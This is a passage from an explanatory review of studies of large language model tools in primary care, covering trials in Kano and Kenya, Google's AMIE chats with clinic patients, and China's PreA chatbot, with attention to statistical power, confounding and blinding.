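Health workers were better at judging the LLM's suggestions about drugs and advice to patients than they were overall. They could barely tell helpful suggestions from unhelpful ones on laboratory tests, where more than half of the LLM's suggestions moved the plan away from the physician's. They also ignored about three-quarters of the useful suggestions about symptoms and examination, perhaps because these meant going back to the patient with more questions. A developer could restrict the tool's advice on tests, which would be more practical than telling health workers to be more sceptical, since they had already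 been trained to treat the feedback as potentially flawed.

The sorting counts any departure from the physician's plan as bad advice, which is a weakness. Physicians ordered tests for only 4 of the 49 patients with anaemia, so a suggestion to test one of the other 45 would have counted against the LLM. Some of the blood pressure advice that the academics valued may also have counted against it.

More highly trained clinicians can also let doubtful advice through. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors who edited LLM-drafted answers to patients said they often left a draft unchanged if it was "not completely wrong", even when they would have advised something else. Unlike the over-trusting doctors in the dermatology study, they had noticed that the draft differed from their own advice.

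### High satisfaction, little measured benefit

A clinic that evaluated the LLM only by asking its staff would have judged it a success. Health workers said it had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. In a survey at the end, all 19 respondents wanted to use it in future, and 17 said they trusted its advice.

Health workers' satisfaction was only a proxy for better care, and it did not correspond to the other measures. The workers could not know whether a changed prescription was right, because they did not treat the patient or see how the illness developed. They may also have valued things not covered by the other measures, such as reassurance or tidier notes. Those benefits are real, and staff won't keep using a tool they dislike, but satisfaction doesn't show that patients would receive better treatment.

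The way health workers were asked about errors also affected their answers. They had to write an explanation whenever they reported an LLM error, and they reported one in only 0.5% of visits, or about 3 of 642. In the final survey, which covered the tool in general, 10 of 18 agreed that it had made errors.

### Limits of the trial

No patient received treatment based on the LLM's advice, so the trial measured the quality of plans rather than patients' health. The health workers knew this and may have taken less care than usual, or they may have taken more because researchers were watching. They also did not face some ordinary pressures, such as patients who insist on a drug. This probably made unnecessary treatment rarer than in normal practice, so the LLM had less of it to prevent.

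Every patient saw a health worker and then a physician. Patients may have described their symptoms more clearly the second time, and the physician also had test results that the health worker did not. Both differences would have made the health workers' plans look worse. They would not have biased the comparison between the original and revised plans, since the health worker wrote both after seeing the same patient.

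The comparison could also miss a benefit that builds up over time. If health workers learned from the feedback, their original plans would improve too, and the difference between the two plans would shrink. A trial that gave the tool to some health workers and not to others could detect this benefit.

Blinding was imperfect. Physicians who guessed which plan had been revised were right 58% of the time, and they tended to rate a plan more favourably if they thought the LLM had helped with it, which would have biased the results in the LLM's favour. Revised plans were judged slightly less harmful, but their lead fell from 2.8 to 0.6 points after the researchers adjusted for this bias.

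The physicians were a reasonable standard, though an imperfect one, as their anaemia testing shows. The academics found serious errors in the physicians' care of only 2 of the 59 patients. J-PAL's *Access to Doctors and Health Outcomes in Nigeria* describes a randomised trial in which doctors posted to Nigerian clinics gave better care than the existing staff, and fewer infants died. Advice that brought health workers' decisions closer to doctors' would therefore probably help patients on average, even if some of the doctors' decisions were wrong.

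The trial tested one model with one prompt, and o1-mini is now more than two years old. A current model might suggest better tests, but its effect would still depend on what the health worker recorded and which suggestions they followed. The setting was also unusual. Sautmann and colleagues' 2025 slides on the trial describe the health workers as better trained than average. In 77% of visits, the workers said they would normally have referred the patient to a physician, so many cases were harder than those they usually treat alone.

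The World Bank's version of the paper concludes that LLM support for frontline health workers is "not yet a public health priority" in low- and middle-income countries. That is a broad claim to base on two private clinics in one dry season. But the results give a health ministry reason to doubt that adding a general-purpose model with a carefully written prompt to its record software will be enough to improve care.

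## AI Consult in Kenyan primary care, from error audit to randomised trial

Clinicians in Kenya have acted on advice from AI models since 2024, whereas in Kano no patient's treatment depended on the model's advice. Researchers have studied one tool, AI Consult, first in an audit of errors and then in a randomised trial that measured whether patients recovered. AI Consult belongs to Penda Health, a company that runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship, and then diagnose and prescribe on their own.

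### From a button to a background check

In the first version of AI Consult, a clinical officer pressed a button in the record software to get comments from an OpenAI model on the patient's notes. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024. In interviews, some clinicians said they had feared that the tool would replace them, but their trust grew with training. They complained of slow internet, recommendations for drugs they could not get in Kenya, and the tool's mistakes, such as taking a local cough syrup for an antibiotic.

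The button itself was a weakness. A clinician who was confident in a wrong diagnosis had no reason to press it.

Clinicians who consulted the model often ignored its reply. Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 for *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). In 62% of the visits, clinicians made no changes in response to the model. The reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and in 67 of these (58%) it appeared in the final notes, but clinicians acted on only about 22% of the beneficial advice.

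Clinicians' apparent preference for bad advice over good may arise partly because they could follow some of the bad advice without changing their plan, whereas good advice usually meant changing it. When Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the most serious cases, most involved omissions, such as AI Consult endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes.

Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that nobody had to ask for advice. Whenever a clinical officer finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the drugs, the record software sends the visit so far to GPT-4o without the patient's name. The prompt includes a summary of Kenyan guidelines and examples of problems of each severity. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

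- green: a tick, with nothing to do
- yellow: a bell that the clinician can open or ignore
- red: a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing

The clinician always makes the decision. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose who she thought had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

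### What it took to get clinicians to respond

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the model ran silently, so researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. The researchers came from Penda and OpenAI, and OpenAI paid for the study.

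In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the software was too slow. With so many visits running at once, advice arrived after the clinician had moved on. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds.

Timing had also been a problem before the launch. In an early design, the model checked the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to retract. Even with the new design, some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone, so Penda coached them to type during the visit.

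Penda also had to decide what should trigger a red alert. Missing vital signs triggered one because clinicians can't assess a patient properly without them. Early versions also raised red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that busy clinicians could not realistically fill, so Penda relaxed that threshold to keep clinicians from starting to ignore all alerts.

In March, Penda began to promote the tool. Respected colleagues in each clinic offered weekly coaching, and managers told each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

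That fall shows that clinicians responded to the alerts, but it is weaker evidence that care improved, because the same model raises and clears the alerts. A clinician can sometimes clear one by adding a sentence to the notes.

### Fewer errors in the notes

To measure errors independently, Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rate the notes from a random sample of 5,666 of the 39,849 visits. The physicians did not know which clinicians had used AI Consult. The table shows results for the main period from March. The error rates are calculated from the published relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

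| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% interval) | Reduction in first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 16.7% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 13.8% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 6.4% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 4.3% |

The 13% reduction in treatment errors thus means about seven fewer errors per 100 visits, and about half of the visits still had one.

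Korom and colleagues attribute the larger effect after February to Penda's coaching. This is plausible, but Penda had also fixed the speed and the prompts by then, so the study can't separate the effect of the coaching from that of the fixes. For diagnosis and treatment, the differences between the periods are small enough to be due to chance. For tests, the reduction was slightly larger in the first month.

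Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, and their agreement beyond chance was only 0.22 to 0.29 out of 1. Random disagreement tends to hide real differences, so it is unlikely to explain the difference found here. A greater concern is that clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, typically about 600 characters per visit by the end of the study, compared with about 490 for the others. Raters may have judged care to be better because the notes were fuller, even if the care was the same. This weakness of record review also appeared in the study by Abaluck and colleagues in Kano.

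The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it, which may reflect extra care or extra typing. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI Consult group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond.

Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, five from the group without alerts and seven from the group with them. Reviewers found no case in which the model's advice had caused harm, but they judged that following its alerts might have prevented two deaths. One patient was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician could not see the alerts. The other was a baby with low oxygen whose clinician had AI Consult but may never have seen the red alerts, because the software did not yet display them reliably.

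### A trial that followed patients for two weeks

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports the randomised trial, which began on 22 April 2025, four days after the earlier study ended. PATH, a global health non-profit, sponsored the trial with money from the Gates Foundation. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial. Two of the paper's authors hold stock options in Penda.

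The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to AI Consult and 51 to the same record software with AI Consult switched off. The trial was cluster-randomised, with each officer's patients forming a cluster. The officers knew which group they were in, but the patients and the staff who later phoned them did not.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Staff phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two family physicians then judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

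The team enrolled 9,691 patients and analysed 9,347. Most of the other 344 had seen more than one clinical officer. The team lost contact with 90 patients, a big improvement on the earlier study.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI Consult group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI Consult affected treatment failure.

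For a time, a mistake in the software's settings gave some control clinicians access to AI Consult. The team recorded 45 such violations, far too few to have hidden a large effect. A separate analysis that left out 33 control patients gave the same odds ratio.

### Why adjustment reversed the direction

The raw figures slightly favour the control group, with an odds ratio of 1.08, whereas the adjusted figure favours AI Consult. Summaries of the trial can therefore give opposite impressions. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives only the raw 2.2% and 2.0%. Michigan Public reports a "23% decrease in treatment failures", which is the reduction in adjusted odds, although the AI Consult group had more failures.

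The reversal is possible because the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. In the earlier study, Penda had split the clinicians evenly within each clinic. In the trial, some clinics ended up with very uneven numbers of patients:

| Clinic | Control patients | AI Consult patients |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 401 | 1,088 |
| Umoja 1 | 723 | 310 |
| Pipeline | 585 | 90 |
| Kawangware | 24 | 329 |

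Some clinics probably have more treatment failures than others whatever software they use, for example because their patients are sicker. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI Consult patients but 9% of the control patients. If its failure rate is high, it will raise the AI Consult group's raw failure rate more than the control group's, even if the tool helps.

The next table shows how this could work, using the real patient numbers from two clinics and invented numbers of failures:

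| Clinic | Failures in control group | Failures with AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 16 of 401 (4.0%) | 33 of 1,088 (3.0%) |
| Umoja 1 | 7 of 723 (1.0%) | 2 of 310 (0.6%) |
| Both together | 23 of 1,124 (2.0%) | 35 of 1,398 (2.5%) |

In this example, patients do better with AI Consult at each clinic but appear to do worse when the clinics are combined, a pattern known as Simpson's paradox. Adjustment avoids this by comparing patients mainly within the same clinic. The adjusted odds ratio is therefore the better estimate of AI Consult's effect, although it is too uncertain to establish a benefit.

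The trial team also reports that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult. The statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so most would be expected to point the same way, and the 14 estimates are not independent confirmations.

### How many patients the trial needed

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. The trial team assumed that treatment would fail for 2% of control patients and that AI Consult would halve this to 1%. A standard formula gives the rough number of patients needed to tell two failure rates, *a* and *b*, apart:

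patients per group = 7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] ÷ (*a* − *b*)²

The 7.85 corresponds to 80% power and the usual 5% threshold for significance. With the team's assumptions:

- patients per group: 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) ÷ 0.0001 = 2,316, or 4,632 in total
- multiplied by 1.5, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results: 6,948
- divided by 0.9, to allow for losing 10% of patients: about 7,700

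The team's target of 9,000 was therefore ample for detecting a halving. But the formula divides by the square of the difference, so smaller effects need far larger trials:

| Reduction in treatment failures | Failure rates | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as the team assumed | 2.0% and 1.0% | 7,700 |
| 23%, close to the adjusted result | 2.0% and 1.54% | 43,000 |
| 13%, like the fall in treatment errors | 2.0% and 1.74% | 142,000 |

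If AI Consult really reduces failures by 23%, a trial of this size had only about a 30% chance of finding a significant result.

The 13% in the last row is what the earlier study would suggest if every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error and AI Consult prevented failures in the same proportion as errors. The true effect could be larger if the tool mainly prevents the most dangerous errors, or smaller if many failures have other causes. In either case, expecting a halving was optimistic. The researchers could not have known this from the error study, which was still running when the protocol, PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), appeared in March.

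The control group's failure rate was 2.0%, exactly as planned, although the trial team attributes the limited precision partly to a lower rate than expected. The problem was the size of the effect the team had hoped for.

Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author and PATH's chief AI officer, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The article applies this number to treatment failures, but it probably refers to hospital admissions and deaths, for which the trial paper estimates more than 100,000. These outcomes affected 0.4% of control patients. To detect a 23% reduction in them, the sample-size formula gives about 144,000 patients, even before allowing for similarities between patients of the same clinician. The team considered extending the trial but decided against it because of the cost and logistics.

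### Better notes, similar prescriptions

The reviewing physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. AI Consult raised the odds of a better rating by a factor of 1.74 for the diagnosis (95% interval 1.28 to 2.36), 1.71 for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34) and 1.68 for completeness (1.24 to 2.27). Chance is unlikely to explain these differences. But the software let clinicians copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so the model may have written some of the text that the reviewers rated highly.

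Counts of particular decisions are harder to improve by good writing, and these showed no significant differences:

| Decision | Control | AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with fever who received antibiotics | 135 of 170 (79%) | 110 of 145 (76%) |
| Patients with fever whose antibiotic treatment was right, including correctly giving none | 79 of 170 (46%) | 61 of 145 (42%) |
| Malaria drugs given without a positive test | 7 of 29 (24%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
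| Adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) |
| Of these, started on treatment | 36 of 153 (24%) | 23 of 132 (17%) |
| Children under five diagnosed with malnutrition, of those assessed | 43 of 120 (36%) | 49 of 130 (38%) |

Most of these groups are too small to rule out a worthwhile improvement. An exception is new diagnoses of high blood pressure, which AI Consult is unlikely to have increased by much (odds ratio 0.85, 95% interval 0.67 to 1.08).

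The physicians' ratings and the counts do not strictly contradict each other, because the ratings cover all sorts of illnesses and the counts cover only a few. But treatment plans that were much better in substance would probably have visibly changed at least one of these common decisions.

Spending on antibiotics fell by an average of $0.15 per patient (95% interval $0.04 to $0.25), while the model cost $0.04 per patient. Across the 4,693 patients in the AI Consult group, the savings were about $700 and the model cost about $190. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to patients with fever about as often with AI Consult as without it, so they may have chosen cheaper ones.

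The saving is tentative because the researchers looked for it after the trial and compared several types of drug without correcting for multiple comparisons. The $0.04 also excludes software development, support and training. However, the tool no longer seemed to slow clinicians down much, as the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

### Good alerts that clinicians did not follow

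The reviewing physicians also assessed 1,000 red alerts. They judged the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424 (91.8% in total). They considered it at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42 cases (4.2%) and were neutral about the rest.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284 cases (28.4%). Since only 195 responses were full compliance, at least 521 of the 716 they considered unjustified came from clinicians who had followed the advice only partly or not at all. Clinicians in Penda's clinics seem to have trusted the advice too little more often than too much.

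The reviewers may have been too strict. They had time to study each case, while Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour. They also could not know about unrecorded reasons, such as a patient refusing a test. Njeri finds the advice helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. This suggests that clinicians skip many alerts because the alerts add little, even if reviewers would call them appropriate.

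A review of red alerts also can't reveal the errors that AI Consult missed, but the earlier study provides some evidence on these. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the model's last response on treatment was red and in 34% of those where it was green. Michigan Public tells its readers that green means everything is OK. A clinician who believed this would miss many errors, even though errors were less common when the last response was green than when it was red.

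The trial found no sign that the tool harmed patients. In the AI Consult group, 14 patients died or went to hospital, compared with 17 in the control group, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. With so few events, the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the trial cannot rule out a near doubling of the odds. The paper describes the assistance as "safe" in its abstract but cautions in its discussion against treating the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety.

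### Interpreting the lack of a measured benefit

The results are compatible with AI Consult having no effect on whether patients recover within two weeks, but also with it lowering the odds of treatment failure by 45%. They make a halving of failures unlikely. The team's best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

Preventing five failures per 1,000 patients would be worth the price of AI Consult, since using it with about 200 patients would prevent one failure and cost $8 in model fees. The small size of the trial is a serious limitation, because it could easily have missed such a benefit.

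The choice of outcome may matter even more. Physicians found treatment errors in about half of the visits in the earlier study, yet treatment failed for only 2% of patients in the trial. Either most of the errors were harmless in the short term, or the follow-up calls did not detect the harm. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, points out in the University of Birmingham's article that many conditions in primary care get better by themselves. Others cause harm slowly, such as untreated high blood pressure, which rarely causes symptoms within 14 days. The baby with the heart defect might also have seemed well when the researchers called.

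Measuring treatment failure can make good care look bad. Korom and colleagues found that patients who received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Someone with a cold may be content with an unnecessary antibiotic but return a few days later if the clinician rightly refuses one. If so, a tool that prevented unnecessary prescriptions might increase return visits.

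The trial team also suggests that care at Penda's clinics was already too good to improve much. Penda audits its clinicians regularly, and earlier automatic reminders had helped raise adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90%. But physicians still found treatment errors in more than half of visits without AI Consult, and fewer than half of the trial's patients with fever had the right antibiotic treatment. Clinicians' decisions therefore had plenty of room to improve, but patients' recovery had much less, since about 98% avoided treatment failure anyway.

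Public clinics with fewer resources may have more failures to prevent, but they may also find it harder to use the tool. Agweyu and colleagues note that Penda's clinicians could act on the model's advice because they had reliable record software, laboratories and drug supplies.

Weak uptake is another likely reason for the result. During the earlier study, Penda coached clinicians and ranked them by how they responded to alerts. The trial added no such incentives, in order to show the tool's effect in routine use. The result is therefore more relevant to a clinic that plans only to switch the tool on, but less informative about what AI Consult could achieve with active support.

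The control group may also have benefited from AI Consult indirectly. About half of Penda's clinical officers had used the new version until a few days before the trial, and some of them were probably in the control group. In the earlier study, the share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, which suggests they had learned to avoid some mistakes. If clinicians in the control group kept those habits, or picked them up from colleagues in the same clinic, the difference between the groups would have shrunk.

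Mateen says he is working to introduce the tool in other countries. A much smaller study could test whether the better notes reflect better decisions. As in Kano, a doctor could examine a sample of patients from both groups on the same day and judge the clinician's treatment without relying on the notes. Treatment errors are so common that a study of about 2,250 patients could detect a fall from 57% to 49%, using the same formula and allowance for patients who share a clinician.

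## Chatbots that take medical histories from clinic patients

AI Consult in Kenya commented on notes that a clinician had already written. Other developers have built chatbots that take the patient's history before the appointment and pass it to the doctor. These have had more encouraging results than the general chatbots that Bean and colleagues gave members of the public to use unsupervised. However, researchers have mostly measured whether the process runs smoothly and whether people like it, which are easier to improve than patients' health.

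### From actors to real patients

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research chatbot from Google that interviews patients by text and suggests possible diagnoses. Google first tested it on trained actors playing patients, as medical schools do in practical exams. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors on 100 cases that each covered several visits, and AMIE did no worse than they did.

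Tests with actors can reveal a chatbot's dangerous mistakes before patients use it. But actors have no real symptoms or fears, and the doctors in Google's early comparisons had to use text chat, which is not how they normally see patients.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with patients at a Boston clinic. (Peter Brodeur also led the study in which o1 did better than doctors on emergency cases.) A feasibility study checks whether a new approach is practical and safe enough to justify a larger trial, not whether it improves care.

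Google still uses simulation when it gives AMIE a new ability. Five months after the clinic results appeared, *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, 2026) described a study of video consultations in simulated settings.

### A supervised chat before an urgent appointment

The clinic belongs to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, and the study ran there from April to November 2025. Each day, a coordinator looked for adults who had booked an urgent appointment about a single problem. Clinic staff had already ruled out a need for emergency care. The researchers excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. Participants also had to speak English as their main language and own a laptop or desktop computer. The clinic invited patients through its website, then phoned them, and offered $25, later raised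 to $50.

Patients booked 1,452 urgent visits during the study. By phone, 140 people agreed to take part, and 114 of them started a chat. Twelve dropped out because of technical failures or departures from the protocol, and the researchers excluded two whose chats turned out to concern pregnancy or mental health. The other 100 finished, and 98 of them went to their appointment. Brodeur and colleagues say they enrolled about 10% of urgent visits, which matches the 140 who agreed by phone, but the 98 patients analyzed make up less than 7%. About half of those 98 were under 50, whereas people over 60 made more than half of all urgent visits.

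AMIE ran on Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro, without extra medical training. It chose each question based on the diagnoses it was considering and the information still missing. It then summarised the patient's history and asked the patient to correct any mistakes. Finally, it listed possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript and a summary.

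A physician watched every chat live by sharing the patient's screen on a video call. The patient could not see the physician, who had instructions to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- the patient seemed about to harm themselves or someone else
- the chat caused the patient significant distress
- the physician saw a potential for clinical harm
- the patient asked to stop

Setting such rules in advance keeps researchers from deciding later that an awkward interruption doesn't count. The team also paused recruitment after the first ten patients to read all their data and check that the supervision worked, then continued with the same protocol.

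### What zero safety stops can show

The supervising physicians did not stop any of the chats. That is reassuring, but a small study can easily miss an uncommon problem. If every chat had the same chance of needing a stop, the chance of seeing none in 98 chats would be:

- if 1% of chats needed a stop: 0.99⁹⁸ = 37%
- if 3% did: 0.97⁹⁸ = 5%
- if 5% did: 0.95⁹⁸ = 0.7%

The study therefore had little chance of missing a rate of 5%, but could easily have missed a rate of 1%. When an event has not happened in *n* cases, the rule of three gives an upper 95% confidence limit on its rate of about 3 ÷ *n*, which here is 3 ÷ 98, or 3.1%.

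The true rate of chats that need stopping could be anywhere from zero to about one in 33, or 3%. At 3%, if the clinic had used AMIE for all 1,452 urgent visits, about 44 chats would have needed stopping. Lowering the upper limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 chats without a stop.

The calculation also treats AMIE as a single system, but the team switched the underlying model to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 chats because replies had become too slow. Each model had about 50 chats without a stop, which gives a limit of 6% for either one alone.

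These limits apply only to patients like those in the study. None of them needed emergency care, so the study could not test whether AMIE recognises an emergency, which ChatGPT Health failed to do with the asthma patient. Patients also knew that a doctor was watching. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this made them less likely to challenge the chatbot with things they had read online. Such challenges can lead a model to give unsafe answers.

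A chat that was not stopped could still contain mistakes, because the physician spoke to every patient afterwards and could correct them then. The preprint from March 2026 lists three remarks by supervisors. In one, a supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency. In another, a supervisor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, a supervisor corrected AMIE's statement that an operation the patient had already had was still to come.

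*The Lancet* published the study in October with a higher count. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, AMIE made something up in one chat and clinical information was added in five. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the total at up to six. Six out of 98 is 6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 13%. Without supervision, the patient's own doctor would have had to notice these problems at the appointment, up to five days later, which could be too late for advice about when to go to hospital.

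The stopping rules also missed one possible harm. Hits Radio reports that a doctor later rated a chat "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed cancer as a possibility and made the patient anxious. Doctors sometimes have to mention cancer, but they can see how the patient reacts and explain how likely it is.

The preprint concludes that such chats before urgent visits are "safe and feasible". Feasibility is well supported, but the evidence on safety covers only supervised chats with selected patients. In the published version, the researchers say the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the UK's Royal College of GPs, likewise told Hits Radio that the study cannot show how safe the approach would be without such close supervision.

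### Diagnoses checked eight weeks later

Three doctors reviewed each patient's record eight weeks after the appointment and settled on a final diagnosis without seeing AMIE's suggestions. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included that diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 of the 98 patients (90%). That match was among the first three for 73 patients (75%) and at the top for 55 (56%).

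These figures may somewhat overstate AMIE's accuracy. For 52 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it often relied on the judgement of the doctor who had seen them. That doctor may have read AMIE's list before the visit and been influenced by it. This can't explain the whole result, because AMIE's accuracy was also high for the 46 patients whose diagnosis was confirmed by a test.

The researchers also compared AMIE's diagnoses and management plans with those of the patients' doctors. AMIE's plan for each patient covered tests, treatment and follow-up, and neither the patient nor the doctor saw it. For each patient, three physicians from a group of eight rated both plans and both lists of diagnoses without being told which were AMIE's. Their ratings did not differ significantly for the quality of the diagnoses or for the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated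 the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

Unlike the doctors, AMIE could not examine patients or read their records. Brodeur and colleagues think this is why it considered more diagnoses and proposed tests that were less practical. The doctors could also read AMIE's chat and often had its help, so the study can't show how AMIE compares with doctors working independently.

The blinding was weaker than the reported 59% suggests. The raters guessed which material came from AMIE in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases. Brodeur and colleagues describe this as "only 59%", but the total includes cases where nobody guessed. When the raters did guess, they were right about 70% of the time (59 ÷ 84).

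### Prepared patients, unread summaries

Patients filled in a standard questionnaire about their attitudes to AI before the chat, after it and after the appointment. Their attitudes were more positive after the chat and remained so after the appointment. But they completed the second questionnaire after talking with the supervising physician, so that conversation may have contributed to the improvement. In interviews, some said the chat had helped them organise their thoughts.

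Most patients also gave AMIE good marks for politeness and listening. But fewer than half felt that it would keep their information confidential or found it honest and trustworthy. Actors in the earlier simulations had rated AMIE higher for trust, perhaps because they had no private information at stake.

Doctors returned questionnaires for 60 of the 98 visits. In 16 of these, they had no chance to read AMIE's material beforehand. In 33 of the other 44, they said it had helped them prepare, and in 25 they thought it might have changed what they did. The "75% helpful" figure in news coverage is based on these 44 visits, so doctors reported a benefit in about a third of all 98 visits.

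Material went unread partly because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record software. Staff had to store each transcript securely and email it to the doctor. Some doctors also found it inefficient to receive the summary at a different time from when they usually prepared for visits. A direct connection could solve both problems.

In interviews, the ten doctors who had seen the most participants said that patients arrived with a clearer account of their illness, which left more time for discussing what to do. Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), emphasises this possible benefit. In an earlier post, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) also hope that such systems will give doctors back time with their patients.

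The study can't confirm either benefit because it had no comparison group. Patients who had filled in an ordinary questionnaire at home might have arrived just as well prepared. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study, and many of its authors work for Google. One of the two doctors who judged whether AMIE's list contained the right diagnosis was a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study. These ties are a good reason for an independent team to run the next trial, though they don't show that the results are wrong.

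### A randomised trial before specialist visits

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot called PreA, based on a small OpenAI model, with a comparison group at two large hospitals in western China. Many patients in China go to a hospital specialist without first seeing a primary care doctor, so the specialist has no referral letter. Patients use a phone to answer PreA's questions about their illness, and PreA writes a report containing the history, one to three possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

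The researchers randomised 2,138 patients and carers to three groups and analysed 2,069. One group used PreA on their own (691 people), another used it with help from a medical assistant (689), and the third did not use it (689). The 111 specialists who saw them came from 24 medical fields. The trial had three main outcomes:

| Outcome | PreA without help | No PreA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
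| Length of consultation | 3.14 min | 4.41 min | −1.27 min |
| Ease of communication, rated by patients and carers (1–5) | 3.99 | 3.44 | +0.55 |
| Value of the report for care, rated by specialists (1–5) | 3.69 | 1.73 | +1.96 |

All three differences are too large to attribute to chance. Consultations were 28.7% shorter with PreA (95% interval 22.7% to 34.8%). Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each PreA report, compared with 4 seconds for the control report. Including this reading time, PreA saved specialists about 1.1 minutes per patient, or 24%. Patients spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, which is more time than the specialist saved.

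The specialists' ratings are less impressive than they look, because the control report contained only the patient's age and sex. Almost any summary of the illness would have been more useful. Tao and colleagues also express the difference as a 113% increase, but percentages mean little on a scale that starts at 1. The same answers on a scale from 0 to 4 would have produced an increase of 268%.

Patients and carers knew whether they had used PreA, which may have affected their ratings. This knowledge is less likely to have affected consultation length, although specialists also knew when they had received a full report and may have hurried those consultations.

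Specialists in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar colleagues who did not take part. This comparison was not randomised, and specialists who already worked quickly may have been more willing to join.

### Shorter visits, similar decisions

Shorter consultations are an improvement only if care does not get worse. Tao and colleagues looked for differences in the specialists' notes and found none, either overall or in areas such as diagnoses, tests and treatment. They take this as strong evidence that specialists did not simply copy the chatbot's suggestions. The hospitals had also made copying difficult by showing the report on the patient's phone.

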